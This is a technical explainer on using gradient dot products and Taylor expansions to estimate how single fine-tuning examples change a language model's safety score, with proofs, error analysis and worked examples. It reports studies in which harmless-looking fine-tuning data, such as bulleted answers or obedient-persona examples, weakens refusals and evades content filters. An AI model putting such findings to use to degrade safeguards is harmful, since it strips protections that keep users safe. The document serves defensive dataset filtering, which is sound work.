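# Estimating how one fine-tuning example changes a model's safety score with a first-order Taylor expansion

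## The effect of one training example on safety

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model on a smaller set of examples, usually to make it better at one job, such as summarising conversations or classifying news. It can also undo part of the model's safety training, the earlier stage in which developers teach the model to refuse harmful requests. Some examples do far more of this damage than others, and anyone who wants to clean a dataset needs to know which. Measuring one example's effect exactly requires fine-tuning again without it and checking whether the model comes out safer, which is far too slow to do for every example. A first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function's change over a small step by its slope times the step, can estimate the effect from a product of two gradients, without the second training run.

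### Weights, gradients and updates

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, its weights. Write θ for all of them together. A fine-tuning example z pairs a prompt with a wanted answer, and the loss L(θ, z) is large when the model gives that answer a low probability. The gradient of the loss, ∇L(θ, z), has one entry per weight: the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. Read as a direction in the space of all weights, it is the direction in which the loss rises most steeply. Gradient descent takes a small step the opposite way:

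$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t, z)$$

The learning rate η is typically around 0.0001 in this literature's fine-tuning experiments. In practice, training averages the gradient over a batch of B examples before each step and usually uses an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales the gradient using those from earlier steps. One full pass through a dataset of N examples (an epoch) takes N/B updates, so E epochs take T = EN/B updates.

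T, the number of updates, can be small. *What's in Your "Safe" Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained chat model from Meta, on 100 examples in batches of 20 for five epochs. Those 25 updates were enough to make the model less safe.

### What a safety score measures

To compute a safety score S(θ), an evaluator gives the model a fixed set of harmful prompts, scores each answer and takes the mean, with higher meaning safer. *GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) bases a method of filtering fine-tuning data on this definition. The usual measure in practice is attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful prompts that the model answers instead of refusing. A lower ASR is safer, so 1 − ASR can serve as a safety score.

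An example's effect on safety is always measured as its effect on a particular score, such as the attack success rate (ASR). Hu and colleagues compute ASR from 100 harmful questions. They search each answer for phrases such as "I cannot" or "unable to", and count an answer with none of them as a success for the attacker. This test is crude because a rambling, useless answer can also count as a success. He and colleagues scored the same set of fine-tuned models with a similar keyword test and with ratings by GPT-3.5, and got ASRs of 94.6% and 71.0% respectively.

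### Harmless-looking examples that weaken refusals

Before fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B-Chat had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0%, as rated by GPT-3.5. He et al. removed openly harmful entries from Alpaca, a public dataset of ordinary instructions and answers, and fine-tuned the model on 100 random examples from the rest. ASR rose to 13%. When they instead used the 100 examples whose internal representations in the model were closest to those of known harmful examples, ASR rose to 71%. Fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples gave an ASR of 65.8%. The examples their methods selected were mostly answers in bullet points or mathematical expressions, which a reader looking for dangerous content would probably not flag.

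Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, found a similar spread within Dolly, another everyday instruction set. They ranked its examples by estimated risk and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on five subsets of 1,000 examples each. From the riskiest subset to the safest, ASR was 71.27%, 29.45%, 10.18%, 7.27% and 2.55%. Because the subsets had the same size and source, the choice of examples explains these differences, apart from random variation between runs.

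These results concern groups of examples, and there is less direct evidence on single examples. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one example at a time and tracked a proxy for the safety score. The proxy fell sharply after training on a harmful example and stayed roughly the same after training on a benign one. So a single example can affect safety, but this is easier when the model trains repeatedly on that example alone than in a real dataset, where it might be one example in a thousand.

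Fine-tuning on a harmless example, such as a bulleted list, can weaken a model's refusals. Experiments in *DataShield* (2026) suggest that benign fine-tuning makes the model more compliant in general without impairing its ability to recognize harm. If so, training on a helpful answer to a harmless question also makes the model more likely to comply with other requests, and some answers have a larger effect than others.

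Content filters are poorly suited to catching examples that reduce safety, because they see only the text, and the damage depends on how that text changes a particular model's weights. Hu and colleagues mixed 1,000 dialogue summaries with 100 "identity-shift" examples, which train the model to take on an obedient persona and contain no explicitly harmful content. Fine-tuning on this mix raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 0 to 0.75, averaged over five random seeds. Filtering the data first with OpenAI's moderation tool lowered the ASR only to 0.29, and filtering with Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, lowered it only to 0.53, with a standard deviation of 0.25 between seeds.

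In the same paper, 100 examples from a dataset with openly toxic content raised ASR only to 0.16. This isn't a clean comparison with the identity-shift runs, which used three times the learning rate and five epochs instead of three. The general point doesn't depend on this comparison, though. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes the same problem in large instruction datasets, where safety can erode "even when no training example looks harmful".

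### The leave-one-out effect

If the text of an example is a poor guide, the natural alternative is to measure the difference that the example makes. Let θ\* be the final weights after fine-tuning on the whole dataset, and θ\* with the subscript ∖z the final weights after fine-tuning on everything except z. The leave-one-out effect of z is

$$\mathrm{LOO}(z) = \mathbb{E}\big[S(\theta^{*}_{\setminus z})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[S(\theta^{*})\big]$$

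*GradShield* defines the effect this way and calls it the Finetuning Implicit Harmfulness Score. The score is positive if the model ends up safer without z, which means z was harmful, and negative if z made the model safer. For example, if the expected safety score is 0.60 with z and 0.61 without it, the effect is +0.01.

The sign is easy to get wrong when moving between papers. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022), a survey of the field, defines leave-one-out influence with the same subtraction, "without" minus "with", but applies it to the loss on a test example. Lower loss is better, so a positive value there marks a helpful example.

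The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average over everything random in fine-tuning, including the order of the data and the starting values of any weights that the fine-tuning method adds to the model. Because of this randomness, two runs on identical data end at different weights and get different scores. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) defines an expected leave-one-out score because a single pair of runs is too noisy. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) treats a dataset as fixing a probability distribution over trained models, and removing an example shifts that distribution. An example could leave average safety unchanged and still make very unsafe runs more common. The leave-one-out effect would miss this because it is a difference of averages.

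An example's leave-one-out effect also depends on the rest of the dataset. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, object that if a dataset contains near copies of an example, deleting one of them is likely to change nothing, even though the copies together matter a great deal. When Hu and colleagues mixed 100 explicitly harmful question-and-answer pairs into their dialogue summaries, ASR reached 0.98. Removing any one pair would probably have left ASR about the same, so each pair could have a leave-one-out effect near zero. Hu and colleagues accordingly expect harmful examples to get high values only as long as the model has not "saturated" on harmful data.

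### The cost of measuring it exactly

That dataset had 1,000 ordinary examples and 100 harmful ones. Measuring every leave-one-out effect takes one fine-tuning run on the full set and one more with each example left out, or 1,101 runs for a single seed. With batches of 8 and three epochs, each run takes about 412 updates, so all the runs together take roughly 454,000 updates.

One seed is also not enough to measure the effect of one example. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that the number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the acceptable error, so halving the error takes four times as many runs. In the identity-shift experiment, ASR rose by 0.75, or 0.0075 per example if the 100 examples contributed equally, which they surely didn't. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.116. With independent runs, about 480 with a given example and 480 without it would bring the standard error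 of the difference down to 0.0075, which is still as large as the effect. An effect of that size is also too small to detect in one run on 100 test prompts, where a single changed answer moves ASR by 0.01.

Giving both runs the same seed and data order helps, because much of the noise may then cancel. *LoRIF* (2026), a study of scalable data attribution, did this for GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million weights. For each of 50 seeds, it trained one model on the full data and 50 leave-one-out models, for a total of 2,550 runs. These runs produced measurements for only 50 examples, on a model about one sixty-fifth the size of those in the safety experiments.

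### Where the idea comes from

Statisticians first studied the effect of a single observation in regression. In 1977 R. Dennis Cook proposed measuring how far a fitted linear model moves when one observation is removed, and by 1982 he and Sanford Weisberg were using the term "case deletion diagnostics". In ordinary linear regression, finding the effect of a deletion takes almost no computation, because a formula gives the new fit from the old one. Neural networks have no such formula. Influence functions, which come from robust statistics, instead measure how the fit responds to a tiny change in the weight on one observation. Removing one of N observations changes its weight by 1/N, so for large N, influence functions can be used to approximate the effect of deletion.

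Koh and Liang (2017) brought this tool to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. They started from the same counterfactual, a model trained without a given point, and called retraining for each point "prohibitively slow". On a simple classifier of handwritten digits, their estimates closely matched the results of retraining for the 500 training points with the largest estimated influence. The theory behind these estimates requires second derivatives and assumes that training has reached the minimum of a bowl-shaped loss, which is far from true after a few hundred updates to a large language model.

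Garima and colleagues dropped the minimum and followed the path of training instead. Their method, TracIn, looks at each update that uses example z and asks how much that update changed the loss on a test example z′. To first order the change is the learning rate times the dot product of two gradients, that is, the sum of the products of their matching entries. Adding up over training, with a share of 1/B for each member of a batch, gives

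$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z,z') = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{t:\,z\in \mathrm{batch}_t}\eta_t\,\nabla L(\theta_t,z')\cdot\nabla L(\theta_t,z)$$

A positive dot product means that a step on z lowers the loss on z′. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) derives this from a single update.

TracIn sums the effects of z's own updates. Hammoudeh and Lowd list it as a method that doesn't estimate leave-one-out influence. Deleting z would also shift the weights from which every later update starts, and the sum leaves out the resulting changes to those updates. He and colleagues nonetheless used a one-step version in 2024 to look for benign data that breaks safety, with known harmful examples as z′. Hu and colleagues used a safety score in place of z′ and proved that, for a small learning rate, the dot product approximates the leave-one-out effect, with the changes to later updates included in an error term.

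## From leaving one example out to a gradient dot product

Hu and colleagues' theorem covers a whole fine-tuning run, but its dot product comes from a single update, which is easy to work out by hand.

### One update

Suppose a model with weights θ trains on one example z. The optimiser turns the loss gradient into an update direction u = g(∇L(θ, z)), where g is the optimiser map. Under plain gradient descent g leaves the gradient alone, so u is just ∇L(θ, z). The weights move from θ to θ − ηu, and a first-order Taylor expansion gives the change in the safety score:

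$$S(\theta-\eta u)-S(\theta)\approx-\eta\,\nabla S(\theta)\cdot u$$

Each entry of ηu is how far one weight moves, and the matching entry of the safety gradient ∇S is the change in safety per unit of movement. The minus sign appears because the optimiser subtracts u.

The leave-one-out effect compares the same two models in the opposite order, as the score without z minus the score with it. Without z there is no update and the model stays at θ, so the sign flips:

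$$S(\theta)-S(\theta-\eta u)\approx\eta\,\nabla S(\theta)\cdot u$$

A positive dot product therefore means that the example is harmful. The loss gradient points towards weights that fit z *worse*, and training moves the model in the opposite direction. If safety rises along the loss gradient, training on z lowers it.

Suppose a model has three weights, θ = (0.2, 0.3, 0.4), and its safety score is S(θ) = 5θ₁² − θ₂ + 0.5θ₃. At these weights, the score is 0.1 and its gradient is (2, −1, 0.5). The optimiser is plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01, which is far larger than in real fine-tuning but keeps the numbers readable.

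| | Harmful example | Harmless example |
|---|---|---|
| Loss gradient | (1.5, −0.5, 2) | (1, 3, 1.6) |
| Dot product with (2, −1, 0.5) | 3 + 0.5 + 1 = 4.5 | 2 − 3 + 0.8 = −0.2 |
| Estimated leave-one-out effect | 0.045 | −0.002 |
| Weights after training on it | (0.185, 0.305, 0.38) | (0.19, 0.27, 0.384) |
| Safety score after training on it | 0.056125 | 0.1025 |
| Exact leave-one-out effect | 0.043875 | −0.0025 |

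The harmless example has the longer gradient, so it moves the weights further. But its effects on the safety score nearly cancel, because the changes to the first and third weights lower the score by 0.028 and the change to the second raises it by 0.03.

Both estimates are slightly off. Halving the learning rate would halve the harmful example's estimate, to 0.0225, and quarter its error, from 0.0011 to 0.0003. The harmless example's error is small in absolute terms but is a fifth of the effect. In general, a large score is more reliable than a score near zero, which may have the wrong size or even the wrong sign.

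The errors come from the curvature of S, which the expansion ignores. *INFUSER* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same expansion to reward one model for writing questions that help another model learn, and gives the omitted term exactly as ½η²uᵀHu, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, at some point between the old and new weights. If the Hessian never stretches a vector by more than a factor of M along that path, the error is at most ½Mη²‖u‖². In the three-weight model, the Hessian's only non-zero entry is 10, so the formula gives ½ × 10 × 0.015² = 0.001125 for the harmful example, which matches the error in the table.

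Single updates to real networks seem to be small enough for the first-order estimate to work well. In *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) found that the estimate for GPT-2 was generally within 10% of the true change from one update, and within 4% when they added the second-order term. Garima and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between estimated and actual changes at each update of a small digit classifier, using 100 test images. Both groups measured changes in the loss on test data, not in a safety score, which could be more sharply curved.

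Real training averages the gradients of B examples in each update. A dot product with an average is the average of the dot products, so under plain gradient descent each example in the batch accounts for (η/B)∇S·∇L(θ, z), regardless of the other examples. Adam's rescaling depends on the whole batch, so under Adam each example's share depends on the others too.

### The proof for a whole run

Hu and colleagues write out their proof for the simplest kind of run, with one example per update and one epoch, so N examples give T = N updates. (They use n for both N and T.) They need to compare the average final score over runs on all N examples with the average over runs that leave one example out and train on the other N − 1.

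They first pair each run that includes z with a run that leaves it out. Both runs use the same shuffle of the other N − 1 examples, and one also has z inserted at a position i chosen at random from 1 to N. Every order of the full dataset comes from exactly one shuffle and one position, so this is equivalent to shuffling all N examples together. If the shuffled order is A, B, C and i is 2, the paired runs use A, B, C and A, z, B, C. The two runs also share every other random choice, such as the starting values of newly added weights, so they are identical until z appears. Pairing doesn't alter the leave-one-out effect, because the average of a difference equals the difference of the averages.

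Next, they write each final score as the starting score plus the change at every update. Let δ(x, θ) be the change in S when a model with weights θ trains on x. Let θₜ be the weights after the first t examples in the run without z, and φₜ the weights in the other run once it has trained on those same t examples and on z. The starting score and the first i − 1 changes are the same in both runs, so they cancel, leaving

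$$S(\theta_{N-1})-S(\varphi_{N-1})=-\delta(z,\theta_{i-1})+\sum_{t=i}^{N-1}\big[\delta(x_t,\theta_{t-1})-\delta(x_t,\varphi_{t-1})\big]$$

This equation is exact. The term before the sum is the effect of z's own update, and each bracket is how much z changes the effect of one later update. The small example has two brackets, one for B and one for C. Both runs train on B, but from slightly different weights, so B changes safety by a slightly different amount in each run.

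The own-update term is the case from the previous subsection:

$$-\delta(z,\theta_{i-1})=\eta\,\nabla S(\theta_{i-1})\cdot g\big(\nabla L(\theta_{i-1},z)\big)+O(\eta^2)$$

Here O(η²) stands for anything no larger than a constant times η² when η is small.

Now for the brackets. Expanding both changes in one of them gives −η times the difference between two dot products, plus O(η²). (The printed proof has the opposite sign at this point, which doesn't affect the size.) The dot products involve the same example x and differ only in the weights at which the gradients are taken:

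$$\nabla S(\theta)\cdot g(\nabla L(\theta,x))-\nabla S(\varphi)\cdot g(\nabla L(\varphi,x))$$

The two sets of weights are close, because z moved the model by only one step, a distance of order η. If the dot product changes smoothly with the weights, its values at the two sets also differ by order η. Multiplying this difference by the η in front makes each bracket O(η²). There are at most T − 1 brackets, so their sum is O(Tη²).

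Averaging over shuffles, positions and the other random choices gives the theorem:

$$\mathrm{LOO}(z)=\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[\nabla S(\theta)\cdot g(\nabla L(\theta,z))\big]+O(T\eta^2)$$

The average is over the weights θ at a random point in a random fine-tuning run. S is a mean over safety prompts, so ∇S is the mean of the gradients for each prompt.

The error term contains all the changes to later updates, and it matters more the longer training goes on. If the example comes last, there are no later updates to change, so the only error comes from its own update.

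### What the proof assumes

Hu and colleagues list three conditions, which aren't quite enough: S is differentiable, the output of g stays below a constant, and the learning rate is small and constant.

In the argument about the brackets, "changes smoothly" has to mean that ∇S and the update direction are Lipschitz in the weights. That is, when the weights move by some distance, the output moves by at most a fixed constant K times that distance. A bounded output doesn't guarantee this. Consider an optimiser map that keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, as Adam's first step nearly does. No entry of its output exceeds 1 in magnitude, so it meets the stated condition. Suppose that, after z's update, one entry of the next example's gradient is −0.0001 in one run and +0.0001 in the other. The map turns these into −1 and +1, so the next update changes the gap in that weight by 2η, although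 z's update moved the weight by only η. A single bracket can therefore be of order η, as large as z's direct effect, and there may be hundreds of brackets.

An error bound of order η² also requires a limit on how fast ∇S changes. If S is only differentiable, even the error from z's own update can shrink more slowly than η².

Proofs of related results make such conditions explicit. In *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019) assume that the gradient and Hessian are bounded and that the Hessian is Lipschitz. The bounded Hessian makes the gradient Lipschitz. They need the Hessian to be Lipschitz because they estimate the later effects, which Hu and colleagues only bound. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025), a paper on choosing fine-tuning data, tracks the gap between a run with an example and a run without it, and also assumes Lipschitz gradients and Hessians.

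The omission probably matters little for plain gradient descent on a network built from smooth functions. Such a network has continuous second derivatives, so a suitable K exists within any bounded region of weights. However, K may be very large, and the theorem does not give a value for it.

K also affects how far the weights of the paired runs can drift apart. Hu and colleagues argue that the weights stay within O(η) of each other because the runs differ by one update. This is true immediately after z, but each later update can multiply the gap by up to 1 + ηK, which compounds to roughly e^(ηKT) over a run. The argument therefore holds only if η is small and ηT stays moderate.

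The proof assumes a constant learning rate, so it does not cover the many fine-tuning runs that lower the rate during training. Suppose the rate falls linearly from η to zero over T updates. Removing z moves every later example up one place, where it trains at a rate higher by η/T. This increase applies to as many as T updates, so their combined effect on the final score is of order η, just like the effect of z itself. However, this shift depends on the other examples and hardly at all on z, so, averaged over positions, it adds nearly the same amount to every example's leave-one-out effect. The ranking of examples should therefore stay the same, but the sign of a small effect might change.

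One way around the problem is to change the definition of removal. Hara and colleagues compare the real run with one that skips z but leaves its slot in place, so that every other example keeps its step and learning rate. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) calls the resulting effect on the loss "trajectory-specific leave-one-out". *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) does much the same by reducing z's weight from 1 to 0 within a fixed sequence of updates. These definitions allow any learning-rate schedule, but they don't describe the effect of deleting a line from the dataset and rerunning the training script, which is what a person filtering data would do.

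Hu and colleagues also say that the proof extends to other batch sizes and numbers of epochs, but they don't write out the extension. Over E epochs with batches of size B, z takes part in E updates with a share of 1/B in each, so η in the leading term becomes Eη/B. With three epochs and batches of 8, as in some of their experiments, that is 3η/8. All examples get the same factor, so it doesn't affect their order. If the trainer averages over the B − 1 examples that remain in a batch after z is removed, each of them counts for slightly more, and the first-order effect becomes the dot product for z minus the mean dot product for the rest of the batch. Hara and colleagues and Bae and colleagues avoid this by continuing to divide by the original batch size.

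### The score used in practice

Computing the theorem's leading term would require a gradient for every example, and one for every safety prompt, at many points along many training runs. Hu and colleagues instead use

$$\mathrm{FIHS}(z)=g\big(\nabla L(\theta_0,z)\big)\cdot\nabla S(\theta_0;x_s)$$

where θ₀ stands for the weights before fine-tuning and xₛ is a single harmful prompt. (They use the name Finetuning Implicit Harmfulness Score, or FIHS, for this approximation as well as for the exact effect.) The formula involves two simplifications: the initial weights replace the whole trajectory, and one safety prompt replaces the full set. It also drops the factor η, which leaves the ranking alone but means that the score is no longer in units of safety. And since attack success rate has no usable gradient, S here is a proxy based on how the model begins its answer.

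Computing the dot product at the initial weights θ₀ increases the constant in the theorem's error bound but doesn't change the rate. Under the Lipschitz condition, the dot product at any point in the run differs from its value at θ₀ by at most a constant times the distance the weights have moved, which is O(Tη). Multiplying by η gives O(Tη²), the same order as the error already in the theorem.

Using only one prompt has to be justified by empirical evidence, because the gradient for one harmful request can differ from the average over a hundred, and lowering the learning rate does not remove that difference. Hu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.92 between scores from one prompt and averages over nine others.

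The first-order estimate can be inaccurate if the slope of the safety score changes during fine-tuning. In their study of risk scoring, Wang and colleagues tracked Qwen3-8B as it was fine-tuned on 5,000 Dolly examples. Early on, the weights moved quickly in directions associated with harmful training, yet the safety score, which came from a reward model, fell only from about 5 to 4. Later the weights moved more slowly, and the score fell below 1. If this is typical, the slope at the start of fine-tuning is a poor guide to the slope later. This wouldn't affect the ranking of examples if all the dot products grew in proportion, but they may not.

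Hu and colleagues give a reason besides saving computation for using the initial weights. The initial model normally still refuses harmful requests, so it is not yet saturated with harmful data and a harmful example can still be recognized as harmful. They also say their score improves on influence functions because it captures the path of training. That description fits the theorem's leading term better than the practical score, which uses only the initial weights.

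### How this differs from TracIn

If −S replaces the test loss in TracIn's formula, with one example per update and a constant learning rate, the result is −η times the sum of ∇S·∇L(θₜ, z) over the updates that used z. Apart from the sign and the averaging over runs, this is the leading term of the theorem for plain gradient descent. The signs differ because TracIn gives a positive score to an example that lowers the test loss, here one that makes the model safer.

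The formulas are nearly the same, but they estimate different things. As Hammoudeh and Lowd explain, TracIn treats the training set as fixed and tracks how the model changes across iterations. It divides the change in test loss over an actual training run among the examples. In its idealised form, with one example per update and exact changes instead of first-order approximations, these shares add up to the total change from the start of training to the end. Leave-one-out effects need not add up to that total.

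The estimate can be far from the true leave-one-out effect when the data contains near copies of an example. Suppose a model has a single weight θ that starts at 0, a safety score S = −θ, and 50 identical harmful examples with the loss ½(θ − 1)². With η = 0.1, each update moves θ a tenth of the remaining distance to 1, and safety falls by 0.995 over the whole run. TracIn divides that fall among the 50 copies, at about 0.02 each on average, and the theorem's leading term is also 0.02. Training on 49 copies brings θ to 0.99427 and training on all 50 brings it to 0.99485, so the true effect of leaving one out is about 0.0006. The effect is this small because the remaining updates are slightly larger when one copy is missing, which makes up nearly all of the difference.

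This doesn't contradict the theorem. Tη is 5 here, which is not small, and the discrepancy is in the error term. Hara and colleagues showed how to estimate the part that goes missing, by carrying the effect of removing z forward through the later updates. For one recorded run of plain gradient descent, in the notation of Wang, Song and colleagues but with S in place of their validation loss, the estimate for an example used at update s is

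$$\eta\,\nabla S(\theta_T)\cdot\Big[\prod_{k=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta H_k)\Big]\nabla L(\theta_s,z)$$

where Hₖ is the Hessian of the training loss at update k and I is the identity matrix. Each factor describes how one later update shrinks or stretches the gap between the two runs. Leave out all the factors, and take the safety gradient at update s instead of at the end, and the plain dot product comes back. In the example with 50 copies every factor is 0.9, and the product brings the estimate down to exactly the right value. The price is a second-derivative calculation for every later update.

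In practice TracIn isn't computed at every update either. Garima and colleagues add up dot products at a few saved checkpoints, and they point out that the total can be read as the influence an example *would* have had if the model had trained on it at each checkpoint, even if the example was never in the training set. GradShield's practical score fits this reading well. It is in effect TracIn with one checkpoint, θ₀, a safety score in place of the test loss, the optimiser map added and the sign reversed. Garima and colleagues advise against using checkpoints from the beginning of training, when the loss fluctuates, but this advice may not apply to fine-tuning, which starts from a model that has already had a great deal of training.

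At θ₀, each of the 50 copies has a dot product of 1. Multiplying by the learning rate gives 0.1, which is about 170 times the copy's true leave-one-out effect and so a very poor estimate of it. The estimate is still more useful than the true effect for cleaning a dataset, because all 50 copies get the same high score and a filter can remove them together.

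## How the error depends on learning rate, number of updates and dataset size

For the 50 copies of one harmful example, the theorem's leading term was more than thirty times too large. All of the difference was in Hu and colleagues' error term, O(Tη²), which depends on the learning rate η, the number of updates T and, through T, the size of the dataset.

### Reading the error term

The estimate is the learning rate η times a dot product, and its error after T updates is at most a constant times Tη². The relative error is therefore at most a constant times Tη, unless the dot product is close to zero. The constant depends on curvature, which is how quickly the gradients of the loss and of the safety score change as the weights move. Tη roughly measures how far training moves the weights, since each update moves them by η times a gradient. So the estimate is good when the gradients change little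 over the distance that the weights move.

Because T = EN/B, Tη equals ηEN/B. At a fixed learning rate, batch size and number of epochs, the relative error therefore grows in proportion to the number of examples. With η = 0.0001, batches of 8 and three epochs, Tη is 0.041 for 1,100 examples, 0.375 for 10,000 and 3.75 for 100,000. The error also depends on the curvature. When Tη is 0.041, the error is at most about 4% of the estimate if the constant is 1, but can be four times the estimate if it is 100.

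Lowering the learning rate η reduces the relative error only if the number of updates T doesn't rise to match. Halving η at the same T halves the relative error, but the model also learns less. Doubling the number of epochs to make up for this brings Tη and the relative error back to their original values. Even infinitely small steps would leave the same kind of error if there were enough of them to cover the same distance.

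The same counting argument applies to batches and several epochs, where the leading term is Eη/B times the dot product. If removing z leaves its slot in each batch empty, the weights of the runs with and without z also differ by order Eη/B. Because of this difference, each later update adds a difference in safety of order η × Eη/B. There are at most T such updates, so the total error is of order TEη²/B, and the error relative to the leading term is again of order Tη.

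Hu and colleagues fine-tuned three chat models on 100 examples drawn from a harmful dataset and from dialogue summaries, and tracked the most likely first word of the answers to harmful prompts. In their training curves, this word changed from "I", which usually opens a refusal, to "Sure" within 10 to 15 updates for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and within 20 to 25 for Llama-2-7B. On data like this, most of a run of several hundred updates would be training a model that complies, but a gradient taken at the starting weights comes from a model that refuses.

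### How far apart the two runs can drift

The count above assumes that the gap between the two runs stays about as large as z made it. But each later update can multiply the gap by up to 1 + ηβ, because the two runs' gradients on the same example can differ by up to β times the gap. Here β, the Lipschitz constant of the loss gradient (also called the smoothness constant), bounds the curvature of the loss in every direction.

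If no gradient is longer than G, the gap starts at no more than ηG, and after k further updates it is at most ηG(1 + ηβ)ᵏ. Let K be the fastest rate at which the dot product of the safety gradient and a loss gradient can change as the weights move. Each later update then adds an error of up to ηK times the current gap. Adding these up gives

$$\text{error from later updates}\;\lesssim\;\eta\,G K\,\frac{e^{\beta\eta T}-1}{\beta}$$

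When βηT is small, the fraction is close to ηT and the bound reduces to the Tη² of the theorem. When βηT is large, the bound grows exponentially. For the run of 412 updates at η = 0.0001, the exponential is 1.5 if β is 10, about 62 if β is 100, and about 8 × 10¹⁷ if β is 1,000. None of these values of β would stop the model from training, because gradient descent on a quadratic loss becomes unstable only when the curvature exceeds 2/η, which is 20,000 here.

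This worst case is rare, because the gap grows this fast only if it lies along a direction in which the loss curves downwards at every update. Along a direction in which the loss curves upwards with curvature λ, each update multiplies the gap by 1 − ηλ, which normally shrinks it. If the loss is convex (it curves upwards or is straight in every direction) and η is at most 2/β, the gap never grows, so Hu and colleagues' statement that the two runs stay within O(η) of each other holds for a run of any length.

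*Leave-One-Out Stable Conformal Prediction* (Lee and Zhang, 2025) bounds how much one extra example can change a model, for both convex and non-convex losses. Lee and Zhang use these bounds in conformal prediction, a way of putting reliable error margins around predictions. For a convex loss and R epochs, the change is at most Rη times constants that don't depend on the number of examples. Without convexity, R becomes κ + κ² + … + κᴿ, where κ is the product of 1 + ηφᵢ over the whole dataset and φᵢ is the smoothness constant for example i. This is the same exponential growth, since κ is roughly e^(βηN). Lee and Zhang found that neural networks were usually far more stable than the non-convex bound suggests. For a small network with one hidden layer, they used the convex bound, and the resulting margins still contained the true values about as often as intended.

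A small gap limits the true effect to order η, but the true effect can be much smaller than that, so the dot product can still be inaccurate.

### Expanding in the example's weight or in the step size

The dot product and the unrolled estimate of Hara and colleagues both come from first-order Taylor expansions, but their errors behave differently. The dot product expands in the size of the steps, while the unrolled estimate expands in the weight that training gives to z.

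To expand in the weight on z, multiply z's gradient by 1 − ε whenever it comes up. Setting ε = 0 gives the actual run, and ε = 1 gives the run without z. Let r be the rate at which the weights change with ε. Differentiating the update rule gives a recursion, which appears in this form in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*:

$$r_{t+1}=(I-\eta H_t)\,r_t+\frac{\eta}{B}\nabla L(\theta_t,z)\ \text{ if } z \text{ is in batch } t,\qquad r_{t+1}=(I-\eta H_t)\,r_t\ \text{ otherwise}$$

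Here Hₜ is the Hessian of the average loss on batch t. Following r to the end of training and multiplying it by the safety gradient there gives Hara and colleagues' formula, which contains a product of factors I − ηHₖ. The differences are that η/B replaces η outside the product and that there is one term for every update that used z.

Estimating the expected effect would require averaging the result over many runs. Hara and colleagues compute the result for a single run by working backwards through training. They start with the gradient at the end of training, apply one factor I − ηHₖ for each stored update, and take a dot product with the gradient of every example in that update's batch. One backward pass covers all the examples, but it needs the weights from every update.

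This formula requires the two runs to stay close enough that the gradient of the loss is nearly linear between them, but the steps can be large. For a quadratic loss, a linear safety score and one epoch, it is exact for that run at any learning rate and any length of training.

The dot product is what remains after a further expansion in η. Multiplying out the factors gives I, then terms in η, then terms in η² and so on, and the dot product keeps only I, with the safety gradient from update s. For batches of one, the largest terms that this leaves out are

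$$-\eta^2\sum_{k=s+1}^{T-1}\Big[\nabla S\cdot H_k\nabla L(z)+\nabla L(x_k)\cdot H^{S}\,\nabla L(z)\Big]$$

where xₖ is the example used at update k and Hˢ is the Hessian of the safety score. The part with Hₖ is the shrinking or stretching of z's effect by the curvature of the training loss. The part with Hˢ comes from the change in the safety gradient as later examples move the weights. The sum has up to T − 1 terms, which is where the T in Tη² comes from.

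At each later update, the unrolled estimate misses only the change in the Hessian between the two runs, which gives an error of order η times the square of the gap. Over one epoch the gap is of order η, so these errors add up to order Tη³. The curvature of the safety score adds one error of order η² at the end. If the steps become smaller and more numerous with Tη fixed, the unrolled estimate's error relative to the effect shrinks to zero, while the dot product's relative error stays the same.

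### A case with an exact answer

Suppose a model has one weight θ, which starts at 0, and the safety score is S = −θ. Every ordinary example has the loss θ²/2, which is smallest at θ = 0, so training on ordinary examples alone leaves θ at 0. The inspected example z has the loss (θ − 1)²/2. Training lasts one epoch, with one example per update.

When z comes up, its gradient is −1, so θ moves from 0 to η. Each ordinary example after that multiplies θ by 1 − η. If m examples follow z, the final weight is η(1 − η)ᵐ, and the model is less safe by exactly that amount than it would have been without z. Since z is equally likely to be in any of the N positions,

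$$\mathrm{LOO}(z)=\frac1N\sum_{m=0}^{N-1}\eta(1-\eta)^m=\frac{1-(1-\eta)^N}{N}=\eta-\frac{(N-1)\,\eta^2}{2}+\dots$$

The safety gradient and z's gradient are both −1 at the moment of the update, so their dot product is 1 and the first-order estimate is η. The error starts with a term of about Nη²/2, as the theorem predicts. With η = 0.001:

| Examples N | Tη | First-order estimate | Exact effect | Estimate ÷ exact | 1/N |
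|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.00095 | 1.05 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.00063 | 1.58 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 10 | 0.0001 |

For large N, the average effect of z over all positions in the training order is 1/N, regardless of the learning rate, because later updates shrink the effect of earlier examples. With η = 0.001, the effect halves with every 693 later examples, so at N = 10,000 it is 0.001 if z comes last but only about 0.00000005 if z comes first. Roughly speaking, z matters only if it falls among the last 1/η examples. The chance of that is 1/(ηN), and the effect is then η, so the average is 1/N.

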